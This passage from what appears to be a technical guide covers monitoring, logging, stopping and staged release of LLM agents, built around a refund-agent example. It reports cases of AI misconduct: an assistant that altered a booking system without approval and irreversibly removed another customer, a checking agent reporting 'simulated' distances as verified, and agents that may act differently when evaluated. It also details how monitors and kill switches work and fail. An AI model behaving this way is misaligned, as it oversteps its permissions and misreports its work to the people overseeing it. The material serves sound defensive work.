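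In the other 11 runs, the origin came after the labelled step. Wang and colleagues checked these runs by hand and found that in most of them the labelled step was a real mistake, but the agents had repaired it and a different fault caused the failure. Because they treat an origin earlier than the experts' label as compatible with it, the comparison can't show whether the model tended to choose steps that were too early.

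The kind of symptom was a poor guide to the origin of a failure. The standard label "incorrect verification", which means that a check approved something wrong, applied to 44 runs, and there were five kinds of origin among them.

| Origin | All 95 runs | The 44 runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 | 16 |
| Invented fact, result or input | 25 | 16 |
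| Misread or ignored information | 10 | 4 |
| Faulty handover between agents | 8 | 6 |
| Fault in a tool or its connection | 7 | 0 |
| Defective task description | 4 | 2 |
| Fault in an outside system | 1 | 0 |

The checking agent needs to see the source to catch an invented fact, and the user's original request to catch a faulty handover. Simply telling it to be more careful in all 44 cases would ignore these differences.

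In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared before the symptom. Agents did not act on it in 88% of those runs. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but was still based on the false belief, so the agents returned to the same loop.

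These figures describe only failed runs. If an agent had noticed the evidence and repaired the error, the run might have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Most successful runs in the coding study by Zhao and colleagues included a recovery, so agents do sometimes respond well to evidence.

Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have reached each error:

| Safeguard | Share of the 95 runs |
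|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| A task description and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping runs that make no progress | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the step where the failure began would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the error came from the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

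Nobody reran the agents with any of these safeguards, so the percentages are opinions about what might have worked. The 74% for an independent judge looks high given the judges' low scores on TRAVERSE, though noticing one contradiction is probably easier than finding the exact first mistake. A safeguard also has to avoid stopping good runs, and the study did not include any.

The annotation is uncertain too. Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well the model's records agree with human annotators, and the model labelled only 38 of them high-confidence. The crash count came from the text search, so it doesn't depend on the model. The runs were mostly research questions and programming in isolated environments, and in 92 of them no action touched a shared or outside system. They offer little evidence about agents that make payments, where it may be too late to undo the harm once the faulty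 step is found.

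## Recording and watching runs after release

Unlike tests, live requests come without a known answer, so the team has to judge the agent by its records and by the state of the systems it has changed. Rerunning a failed request is a poor substitute for a good record. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought together more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists reproducing incidents among the difficulties they identified, because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions.

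### What to record

| Record | In the refund run | What the team can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The model, instructions, harness, tools and refund policy in use on 20 June | Whether a recent change caused the failure |
| Full context at each step | The text the model received before step 3 | What the agent could have known |
| Calls and results | The request for order 1058 and the reply, 8 June | Where the wrong date entered |
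| Blocked actions | A refund that the payment service rejected | What the agent tried to do |
| Approvals | Who approved a payment, when, and what they saw | Whether that person had the facts needed to refuse |
| Outside effects | The reference number of the $80 payment and the message to the customer | What the shop has to put right |

Blocked actions are easy to overlook because they do no damage. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA included them in a voluntary guide to handling incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. The evidence to preserve includes rejected actions and tool calls, along with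 time-stamped logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, according to two lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

The agent must not be able to change the record. Several US banks now prevent their agents from accessing activity logs and passwords, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). One of the article's unnamed sources said banks also need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it.

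Customer conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes card numbers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends masking or minimising personal data in the logs. But if the team deletes every number, it loses the order number, which is the only clue to the fault at step 3. It could instead replace each name and address with a code that stays the same throughout the run, and leave order numbers and dates as they are. An order number can still be used to identify a person through the shop's database, so the team should also limit who can read the logs.

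Amazon Web Services (2026) advises companies to check that they keep logs at least as long as they usually take to detect a problem. If the shop deletes its logs after 30 days and a customer notices a missing refund after six weeks, nobody can reconstruct the run. Longer storage can conflict with privacy law and the shop's own deletion schedule. National Law Review suggests resolving such conflicts before an incident. Amazon Web Services also recommends a drill in which analysts retrieve the evidence for a simulated incident.

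### The OpenTelemetry format

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It divides a run into spans, each of which covers one piece of work, such as a model call or a database query. A span has a name, a start time, an end time, a status and a set of labelled values called attributes. It also carries the identifier of the whole trace and that of the span that started it, so the spans form a tree. Part of the bad refund run might look like this:

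| Span | Started by | Some of its attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent run | None | Agent version, case number |
| Model call, step 3 | Refund agent run | Model version, number of tokens |
| Tool call, open order | Refund agent run | Order 1058, date 8 June |
| Database query | Tool call, open order | Name of the database |

If the harness sends the trace identifier with each request, the payment service can attach its spans to the same trace. The team then sees the agent's decision and the resulting payment on one timeline.

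Two common settings can leave gaps in the record. Many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to measure a website's speed but loses rare failures. Recording software may also omit the text of prompts and replies unless the team chooses to record it. Without that text, the trace would show that the agent opened an order at step 3, but perhaps not which one. The status of the spans wouldn't help either, because every tool worked in the bad run and no span would report an error.

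### Which signals arrive in time

| Signal | Example from the refund agent | When it arrives | Can it stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken invariant | A refund on an order more than 30 days old | Before the payment, if the check runs first | Yes |
| Loop or stall | The same order lookup five times in a row | During the run | Yes |
| Hand-over to a person | The agent passes a disputed case to an employee | During the run | Yes, because the agent waits |
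| Outcome check on live data | The agent promised a refund, but the accounts show no payment | Seconds to hours after the action | Rarely |
| Shift in tool use | Fewer runs include a look at the refund policy | Hours to days | No, but it can protect later runs |
| Complaint | A customer's refund has not arrived | Days to weeks | No |
| Weekly sample | A reader notices a misleading explanation | Up to a week | No |

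Where an invariant check runs matters as much as how it is worded. A 30-day rule prevents a wrong payment if the payment service applies it before paying, but a script that applies it to last night's logs can only count the wrong payments already made.

Loops are easy to detect. In the coding runs studied by Zhao and colleagues, agents in 15% of failed runs mainly repeated the same approach once they could no longer recover. They continued for a median of 17 more steps, and these runs accounted for 29% of all wasted steps. Counting identical calls would probably catch many such runs, but an agent may have good reason to repeat a call, such as to check whether a slow payment has arrived. The team can base its limits on the length of successful runs. Some banks cap how long an agent can work and how much work it can do, according to Reuters.

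Outcome checks and complaints tend to reveal opposite errors. The kettle's owner is unlikely to complain about receiving $80, but a nightly comparison of refunds with order dates would reveal the mistake. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, there is no payment to compare, but the customer may complain. Neither would reveal a wrongful refusal if the customer gave up without complaining.

A change in tool use can show up quickly in a busy service. If the agent used to read the policy in 90% of runs and now does so in 85%, comparing about 680 runs from before the change with 680 from after it would usually reveal the difference. At 10,000 runs a day, the service collects 680 runs in less than two hours. The cause may be harmless, such as a rush of customers who only want to know where their parcels are. A rise in hand-overs may mean that a tool has broken, and a fall may mean that the agent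 has begun to decide cases it should pass to a person.

Reading a random sample is slow, but it can reveal problems nobody thought to check for. If 2% of runs are bad, a sample of 100 will contain two bad runs on average and none 13% of the time. If 0.1% are bad, the sample will miss them all 90% of the time. Experts took about 27 minutes to label each failed run in Who&When, and at that pace 100 runs would take 45 hours. Ordinary refund conversations should be quicker to read. The team can add a second sample of unusual runs, such as very long ones, but should count it separately because it will contain more failures than normal traffic.

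The agencies' guide also suggests decoys, which it calls canaries (unrelated to canary releases). For the refund agent, a decoy could be an invented customer account that no real request involves. If the agent opens that account, it has gone outside its task.

Some monitors are designed to check a run only after it ends. They can send suspicious cases to a person, but they can't stop the run that caused the alert. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents worked this way in March 2026, examining their tool use and reasoning after each session, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

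### Predicting failure from the start of a run

An invariant covers only dangers that somebody has written down. A language model could watch for a wider range of problems by reading each run as it happens. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 600 of their coding trajectories, half of them failures. They cut them at different points to make 2,659 partial runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each partial run without knowing how the full run ended and predicted whether the agent was already past recovery. It received either the task's name alone or the name and the main requirements.

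The monitor was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, a measure called precision. But with only the task's name, it caught just 18.2% of the cases that were past recovery, a measure called recall. Adding the requirements raised recall to 28.8%. The improvement depended on the cause of the failure:

| Cause | Recall with the task's name only | Recall with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
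| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Lack of capability | 12% | 30% |

An obstacle in the environment often shows in the agent's behaviour, for instance as repeated error messages. The monitor can detect an ignored requirement only if it has access to that requirement. With the requirements, it still raised false alarms on only 2% to 3% of the early parts of successful runs, so they did not simply make it flag tasks for being difficult.

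The monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before the point of no recovery, and its median lead time before that point was zero. Such a monitor could still save money by ending coding runs that can no longer succeed. It would help less with the refund agent, because the run can't be recovered once the agent pays.

Like the 30-day check, the refund monitor would have to take the kettle's date from the shop's database, not from the agent's context. A simple check in the payment service would then do the same job more reliably.

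### Why most alerts can be false

The precision of 82% comes from a sample in which half the runs had failed. Failures are usually much rarer in live use. Suppose the refund agent completes 10,000 runs a day and 2% of them fail. Suppose also that a monitor catches 90% of the failed runs and raises a false alarm on 5% of the successful ones.

| | Bad runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 180 | 490 | 670 |
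| No alert | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alerts, or 27%, concern a bad run. If a person needs five minutes for each alert, the day's alerts take 56 hours to review.

If b is the share of runs that are bad, r the monitor's recall and f its false-alarm rate, the precision is

rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

When failures are rare, precision depends mostly on the false alarm rate, f. Catching every bad run would raise precision only from 27% to 29%. Reducing f from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%, with 278 alerts a day. Precision also falls as the agent improves. If only 0.2% of runs are bad and the monitor stays the same, just 18 of 517 alerts are real.

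Zhao's monitor would also do much worse on this traffic. With a recall of 28.8% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, it would raise about 303 alerts if it read each run once. Only 58 of these (19%) would be real, and the monitor would miss 142 bad runs. Reading each run after every step would give it more chances both to catch failures and to raise false alarms.

A second check can make the alerts manageable. Suppose a script compares every flagged run with the shop's database, keeps 95% of the real cases and clears 90% of the false ones. That leaves 171 real cases among 220 alerts, a precision of 78%. The gain would be smaller if both checks made the same mistakes, for example by relying on the date in the agent's context.

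The response to an alert should depend on how reliable the alert is. If the harness ended every run that the first monitor flagged, it would cut off 490 good runs a day. Holding the payment for a few seconds while the script checks the database would inconvenience the customers in those runs much less. An exact rule, such as the 30-day limit, should raise almost no false alarms, so the payment service can enforce it without waiting for a person.

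### Stopping a running agent

A message that tells the agent to stop is only more text in its context, and the agent may continue to use its tools. The control has to sit outside the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any job that uses a model in the company's research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room.
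2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If somebody has ordered a stop, the engine refuses the request.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because research code varies between teams and changes often, while all model requests pass through a few uniform systems. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. It isn't immediate because the engines briefly store recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

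If Control Room itself fails, it also blocks model output. At launch this applied only to frontier research, with other research to follow within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The same article reports that the model monitoring training can order a stop without waiting for a person. This matters because some failures may develop faster than people can respond, a concern participants raised at NIST's workshop, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

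The evidence about Control Room comes from OpenAI itself. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results, and no figures on how often the system has ended jobs or acted on false alerts. The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor triggers the stop. If each of the refund agent's six steps takes four seconds, the whole run takes 24 seconds and could finish before the stop takes effect.

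Cutting off the model doesn't stop everything the agent has started. CIOL points out that the underlying research process may continue after Control Room has blocked its access to the model. A payment that the refund agent has already placed in a queue could likewise go through. To stop the agent completely, the shop would have to:

1. refuse further model calls for the run;
2. revoke the agent's access to payments, customer data and e-mail;
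3. cancel queued payments, automatic retries and scheduled messages;
4. stop any work it has delegated, such as a bookkeeping agent's entry for the refund;
5. list the actions that have already taken effect and give the case to a person.

The fourth step depends on knowing what the agent started. Reuters reports that US banks are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent from other systems and identify the processes it created. The banks are also studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials, since those would still work after the agent's own access was revoked. If the fault is in instructions that many runs share, the shop has to pause all of those runs.

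Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. Amazon Web Services warns that companies often improvise during an incident, and that killing an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on it. If the shop stops the refund agent after it pays a refund but before it records the refund in the order database, an employee may later see no record of the refund and pay the customer again. The list of completed actions reduces this risk, but reversing those actions is a separate task.

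For these reasons the shop should practice stopping agents before it needs to. The stand-down drill described earlier checks that an agent loses access and stops all activity. The shop can make the drill harder by stopping test runs when a payment is queued or a task has already been delegated, and measuring the time from the stop order to the last action. It should also turn off the monitor during one drill, because the agencies' guide asks for a shutdown policy that covers failed monitors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

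People have to take over the work when an agent stops. Reuters reports that banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. A shop with 10,000 refund conversations a day would need at least a queue and a message telling customers when to expect an answer. Without a workable backup, staff may hesitate to stop the agent.

### From an incident to a new test

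The guide from NIST, NSA and CISA defines an "SI control incident" as a case in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example. They exclude actions that an attacker caused by planting instructions in the agent's input, because they treat those actions as instructed. The distinction helps identify the cause, but the shop needs a new test in either case.

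The guide also covers near-misses. If the payment service blocks the kettle refund, the shop loses nothing, but the agent has still opened the wrong order. Such near-misses will probably outnumber wrong payments once the block is in place, so they are a good source of test cases.

After the kettle incident, the team could proceed as follows:

1. Save the trajectory, the versions and the relevant database records before anybody changes them.
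2. Search earlier runs for the same pattern, in this case a refund on one order after the agent read the date of another.
3. Find the decisive step by correcting it and repeating the run several times.
4. Add the kettle request to the regression tests, together with a similar request for which a refund is due.
5. Repair the agent, then run the new tests and the old ones.
6. Replay the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it.
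7. Check that the monitors, logs and stop mechanism work before the agent resumes.

According to National Law Review, the guide includes the replay and the checks before restarting. It also recommends having people verify the key facts and a model from a different family cross-check them. A model related to the agent's own might share its blind spots. The replay covers only the recorded payment, so the team still needs the new tests to check whether the repaired agent handles similar requests correctly.

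The shop should also give customers and other companies a simple way to report problems, since they may notice an incident before the shop does. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting up channels to receive incident reports and information from affected third parties.

### How little incident reports disclose

Teams could also write tests based on other companies' incidents if the reports contained enough detail. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, examined 59 public reports of incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that 24% of the incidents (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% (about seven) with the exact model and version. The median time from the agent's first harmful action to publication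 was 70 days.

Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject, and whether a cause is "fully" disclosed is open to interpretation. The count also leaves out incidents that companies never made public, so it can't show how often they disclose nothing.

Missing details in incident reports limit what other teams can learn. If a report describes a wrong payment but omits the model version, the instructions and the tool's output, another team can copy the customer's request but can't tell whether its own agent has the same fault.

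Some delay in disclosure is reasonable, because a company may need to fix a weakness before describing it. Jack Nelson, head of information security at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that this may mean warning users of the affected software before the public. He suggested the catalogue of known software vulnerabilities as an imperfect model for AI incidents. In their guide, the agencies ask operators to give affected parties timelines and transcripts and, where appropriate, to share details with the public as early as feasible. Companies don't have to follow this advice, but they must still meet any legal duty to report.

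## Releasing in stages, and going back

A repair can fix one fault in the refund agent and introduce another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested five versions of a prompt on two small models. Adding general rules to the user's prompt cut one model's score from 26 to 9 out of 30 on a test that required answers to cite retrieved documents. On a test of extracting data in a fixed format, stricter instructions about the output raised both models' scores. The 30 cases were variations on a smaller hand-written set, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Even so, a team should treat a change of wording as a new version and try it on a few customers first.

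### Six stages

Each stage exposes the new version to something that the earlier stages lacked:

1. Offline tests use saved tasks and simulated tools.
2. The sandbox adds real software on an isolated computer, with faults put in on purpose.
3. The shadow run adds live requests, but the harness only logs the actions that the new version chooses.
4. In the approval stage, the actions have real effects, but an employee has to agree to each one first.
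5. In the canary release, the new version acts alone for a small share of customers.
6. Wider use raises that share in steps.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar sequence of stages, without the approval stage, for software that controls systems such as networks. Full deployment comes last, after the team has tested its monitoring and its procedure for returning to the old version.

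The need for an approval stage depends on what the agent can do. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests that limiting a release to a small share of traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. A shadow run or human approval may be more suitable if the agent can change records or trigger outside work. The refund agent makes payments, so its plan should include both. Lonkar's advice is for agents that propose changes to themselves, and nobody has tested the scheme on a real agent.

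Before a stage begins, the team should write down the test for entering it, the exposure it allows, the condition for stopping it and which person can stop it. A team that chooses its stop condition after seeing the results can easily find reasons to continue. Lonkar adds that the agent must not change itself during a canary release, because the version being observed would no longer be the one that passed the tests.

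### Three ways to limit exposure

The agent's permissions and how easily its actions can be reversed matter as much as its share of the work, which is the most obvious thing to limit. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refund conversations a day. An agent that only drafts replies for employees can't pay anyone, even if it works on all 10,000. But an agent that handles 1% of them and can refund up to $5,000 each time could pay out $500,000 in a day if every run went wrong. A $100 limit per refund would reduce that to $10,000, and a $1,000 daily limit on all its refunds would reduce it further. The payment service can enforce both limits whatever the model does.

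*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, recommends increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases. In its invented example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, e-mail and contracts to avoid friction, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. A team should therefore reconsider the agent's permissions at every stage.

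Some actions can't be undone even if they involve no money. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

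The shop can make some actions easier to reverse by delaying them. If it holds each refund for 24 hours before sending the money, an employee can cancel a wrong payment in that time. The nightly comparison of refunds with order dates would then find mistakes before the money is sent instead of after.

Teams should preferably loosen one limit at a time. If the shop raises the agent's share from 1% to 5% and removes the 24-hour hold on the same day, it won't know which change caused a rise in losses.

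### A release plan for the refund agent

The figures in this plan are illustrations, which a real shop would have to set according to its own losses and traffic.

| Stage | Entry test | Exposure | Stop condition | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Correct reference runs pass and an agent that does nothing fails | None | A broken invariant, or a clear fall on the regression tests | Head of testing |
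| Sandbox | The frozen version passes the offline tests | None intended; isolated systems and invented customers | An attempt to reach a live system, or a double payment after a timeout | Head of testing |
| Shadow run | The stand-down drill succeeds, and the agent has no means of paying or writing to anyone | 1,000 live conversations, read-only | A change to any live record | Engineer on duty |
| Approval | Employees have reviewed every shadow run in which the two versions reached different decisions | 1% of customers; every payment or refusal waits for an employee | A proposed payment without an identity check, or more than one wrong proposal in 100 | Any refund employee |
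| Canary release | 500 decisions without a serious error, and a successful rollback drill | 1% of customers, $100 per refund, $1,000 a day, 24-hour hold | One wrong payment or disclosure, or twice the old version's rate of complaints | Any refund employee, the engineer on duty, or an automatic monitor |
| Wider use | 3,000 canary runs without serious harm, after time for complaints to arrive | 5%, then 25%, then all customers | The same as for the canary release | The same as for the canary release |

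Stopping a release should require less approval than restarting it. For example, an employee who sees a wrong refund can stop the release without asking anyone, but the heads of testing and customer service must both agree to resume it. If one person had to approve both stopping and restarting, the agent might keep making payments while that person was asleep.

At 100 conversations a day, the approval stage needs five days to reach 500 decisions. If each decision takes two minutes, an employee spends a little over three hours a day on them. Finding no serious errors in 500 decisions would suggest a true rate below about 0.6%, provided the employees catch every error. They may miss some, particularly after approving a long series of correct proposals. The shop can check for this by occasionally inserting a refund it knows to be wrong, such as the kettle's, and cancelling it if an employee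 approves it.

The approval screen has to show the order date from the shop's database. If it shows only the agent's summary, "order within 30 days", the employee can't spot the mistake. The employee should also see refusals, because when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, there is no proposed payment to review. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

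### What a shadow run can compare

In a shadow run, the old version serves the customer while the new version receives the same request. This works well for software that reads the current state of its environment each time it acts. In the sample code from *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the new controller receives live measurements at each step and logs its choice, while the old controller keeps running the system.

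A shadow run has the same problem as a replay, because an agent's next observation is the reply to its last action. If the old version opens order 1058 at step 3 and the new version tries to open order 1041, the live run contains no reply to the new version's action.

If the two versions choose the same action with probability q at each step, and the steps are independent, they choose the same action at all n steps with probability qⁿ.

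| Agreement per step | Six-step runs comparable to the end | 20-step runs | 50-step runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 53% | 12% | 0.5% |

If the two versions agree 90% of the time at each step, they reach the payment decision at step 5 with the same history in 66% of runs. Only those runs remain comparable, and they are a biased sample because the new version has behaved like the old one in them. A tester who drops the other runs will find few differences and may wrongly conclude that the update is safe.

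Some disagreement is only random variation, as in Khatchadourian's repeated runs of an unchanged financial agent. The team should first run a second copy of the old version in shadow. If the two copies agree on 91% of steps, 90% agreement between the old and new versions is little evidence of a change.

Testers can compare more steps by giving the new version the old version's history at every step and asking only for the next action. Each six-step run then yields six comparisons, which would show that the versions choose different orders at step 3. However, the new version never continues from its own actions, so this method can't show whether a mistake would grow or disappear.

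The team can also let the new version make its own read-only calls. The refund agent mostly looks things up before the payment, so the harness can allow those calls, supply the result of the live identity check, and block payments, messages and saved notes. In the kettle case, the new version could open order 1041, see 2 May and log a refusal while the old version pays $80. An employee can compare the two decisions with the shop's policy. The new version has to read the order before the old version pays, or read a copy from before the payment, because the live record will show a refund afterward.

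The shadow run still can't show how the customer would have responded to the new version, because she received only the old version's message. She might have disputed the refusal or persuaded the agent to make an exception. A simulated customer could continue the conversation from that point, which would make this a sandbox test that began with a real request.

### How large a canary has to be

Suppose the new version causes serious harm in one run in 1,000. A canary release of n independent runs then has a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of including at least one such run, and the expected number is n/1,000.

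| Canary runs | Chance of at least one harm | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 300 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

A canary of 3,000 runs will probably reveal the harm, but it will also harm three customers on average. If the team detects every harm immediately and stops at the first, that average falls to 0.95. If the team detects only half of the harms, it needs about 6,000 runs for the same 95% chance of noticing one, and the release will harm six customers on average if it runs to the end.

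The team can choose how quickly to collect the 3,000 runs. This table assumes 10,000 conversations a day and a harm that takes seven days to discover, for instance because the team learns of it only through a complaint.

| Share of customers | Days to reach 3,000 runs | Expected harms in seven days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 6 | 3.5 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 17.5 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 70 |

At 5%, the canary completes its 3,000th run one day before anybody could have discovered the first harm. The team might then report 3,000 clean runs and open the new version to all customers just before the first complaints arrive. The team should count a run as clean only after the usual delay for complaints has passed.

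Under the plan's stop condition, one wrong payment pauses the release while somebody investigates. This is deliberately stricter than a statistical test. A single harm does not show that the new version is worse, because the old one may do the same harm equally often. For common failures, the team can compare the two versions' success rates over the same days. The old version still serves 99% of customers, which gives a large comparison group, so about 400 canary runs would usually be enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85%. The team also has to allow for checking the results repeatedly, as in any test that may stop early.

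The shop should assign customers to versions at random and keep each customer on the same version. Otherwise a customer who contacts the shop twice about a kettle might get the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, and the team couldn't tell which version caused her complaint. Random assignment also prevents the team from choosing easy cases. But a random 1% of customers will still make few unusual requests. If one request in 500 involves a disputed card payment, 3,000 runs will include about six.

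### Nubank's rollout

Gupta and colleagues also describe how Nubank released its card-delivery agent. The company gave each variant 1% of traffic at first, then increased its share. It used scores from its model graders to rule out variants that did not look promising.

Nubank judged the live variants mainly by a satisfaction score and a self-service rate. The satisfaction score came from a survey right after the conversation and is a version of the net promoter score, which is the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics and runs from −100 to 100. The self-service rate is the share of requests that customers resolve without a human employee. Nubank tracked both because a company can raise satisfaction but lower self-service by passing every difficult or angry customer to an employee.

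The card-delivery agent gained 37 points in satisfaction and 29 points in self-service, but it started from a weak first variant that could only search a knowledge base and transfer the customer to a person. Later variants added a step-by-step procedure, access to delivery data and the ability to order a replacement card. The gains therefore come from these added capabilities as well as from careful testing.

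Nubank reports live results for five agents, in percentage points.

| Agent | Change in satisfaction | Change in self-service | Satisfaction compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop in self-service for product explanations to temporary failures in requests to the language model. Tests run only with a working connection would not reveal that kind of drop.

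### Can offline scores replace a live trial?

Among the card-delivery variants, those that failed fewer offline checks also had higher customer satisfaction. The two best variants had failure rates about 20 to 25 points lower than the first, and satisfaction scores 37 points higher. Another variant hardly improved offline and gained almost nothing live. Gupta and colleagues conclude that offline scores reliably predict live results.

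About ten variants are too few to measure the relationship precisely. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. If it were 0.8 among ten independent variants, the 95% interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95. Many of the variants also built on earlier ones, so they were not independent. The new tools probably improved both the offline scores and customers' satisfaction, so the pattern is weaker evidence about small changes to an agent whose tools stay the same.

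Nubank also used the offline scores to decide which variants to drop, so it has little evidence about whether customers would have liked the low-scoring variants and can't tell how many good ones it rejected.

The relationship between offline and live gains doesn't carry over from one agent to another. The debt-management agent's failure rate fell by only 3.5 points, but its satisfaction score rose by 40. The credit-limit agent cut two kinds of failure by about 15 and 11 points and gained only 4.5 points in satisfaction. The agents had different checks and customers, so a team can't predict a live gain from an offline one without data on its own agent.

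The shop has to check the refund agent's payments against its policy separately, because even a perfect correlation with satisfaction would not show that the agent is safe. An agent that refunded everything would do well in the survey.

Offline graders can also overrate the new version. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten proposed updates, about half of them harmful. The harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, but the grader overrated every update by 0.25, so they appeared to raise it by 0.15. A gate that relied on the grader's scores accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 series. A stricter gate, which measured the grader's error on a separate sample and allowed for it, accepted no harmful updates. With 5,000 cases in each sample, however, it also rejected about a third of the good ones. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and do not show how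 often real graders overrate updates this much.

Nubank's evidence supports using offline scores to discard weak versions, but not skipping the canary release when a version scores well. Another reason for caution, given in the May 2026 guidance, is that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated.

Small losses can add up over repeated releases. If the shop accepts any version that is at most one point worse than the last, the agent could be ten points worse after ten releases, although every version passed. Lonkar proposes comparing each new version with a fixed reference, such as the first version the shop approved. If the shop later adopts a new reference, it has to compare that with the old one and add up the losses it accepts. Suppose it allows a loss of two points against the current reference and one point at each of three changes of reference. The total decline then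 can't exceed five points if all the comparisons are correct.

### What the team has to restore

Rolling back to an old version means restoring everything that determined how it behaved. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) treats a system's behaviour as the joint product of its code, data, model, prompts and environment, all of which a team has to keep the same to reproduce it. Rolling back the refund agent therefore means restoring its model, prompts, tools and permissions together.

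A team that restores only one part of an agent can bring back a fault it had already fixed. When Gupta and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in an agent at Nubank, the agent stopped looking up customer data before answering, because the old prompt had never explicitly told it to. They added that instruction, and the GPT-5 version then did better than the GPT-4.1 version. If they went back to the old prompt but kept GPT-5, the agent would again fail to look up the data.

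Permissions can cause similar trouble. Suppose the new refund agent can issue vouchers, and its prompt explains when it may do so. If the shop restores the old prompt but leaves the voucher tool in place, the agent can still issue vouchers but no longer has instructions on when to do so.

The old model may no longer be available. Commey notes that companies often update the models they provide, sometimes without a clear version number. The shop should request a fixed version by name and find out how long the provider will keep it. The shop also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on any model, such as a form that sends refund requests to employees.

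Some things should stay current during a rollback. If the shop shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14 last week, restoring the old package must not bring back the old policy. Keeping the policy in a separate, current file prevents this, but the team has to test the old agent with the new policy because the two have never run together.

Lonkar recommends a complete recovery package, tested in advance. It may include the earlier configuration, the versions of tools and services, the settings that route customers to each version, and the steps for converting stored memory back to its old format. Memory needs particular care because the new version may have saved false notes. If a false note such as "kettle ordered 8 June" remains after the rollback, the old agent can repeat the new one's mistake.

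An update or a rollback can also arrive while an agent is halfway through a task. According to Ge and colleagues, Anthropic ran the old and new versions side by side in its Research feature and gradually moved traffic from the old to the new, so that active runs could continue. This works for an ordinary update. If the new refund agent is making wrong payments, the shop should instead stop its runs, record how far each one got and pass the cases to employees.

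### Payments and messages stay as they are

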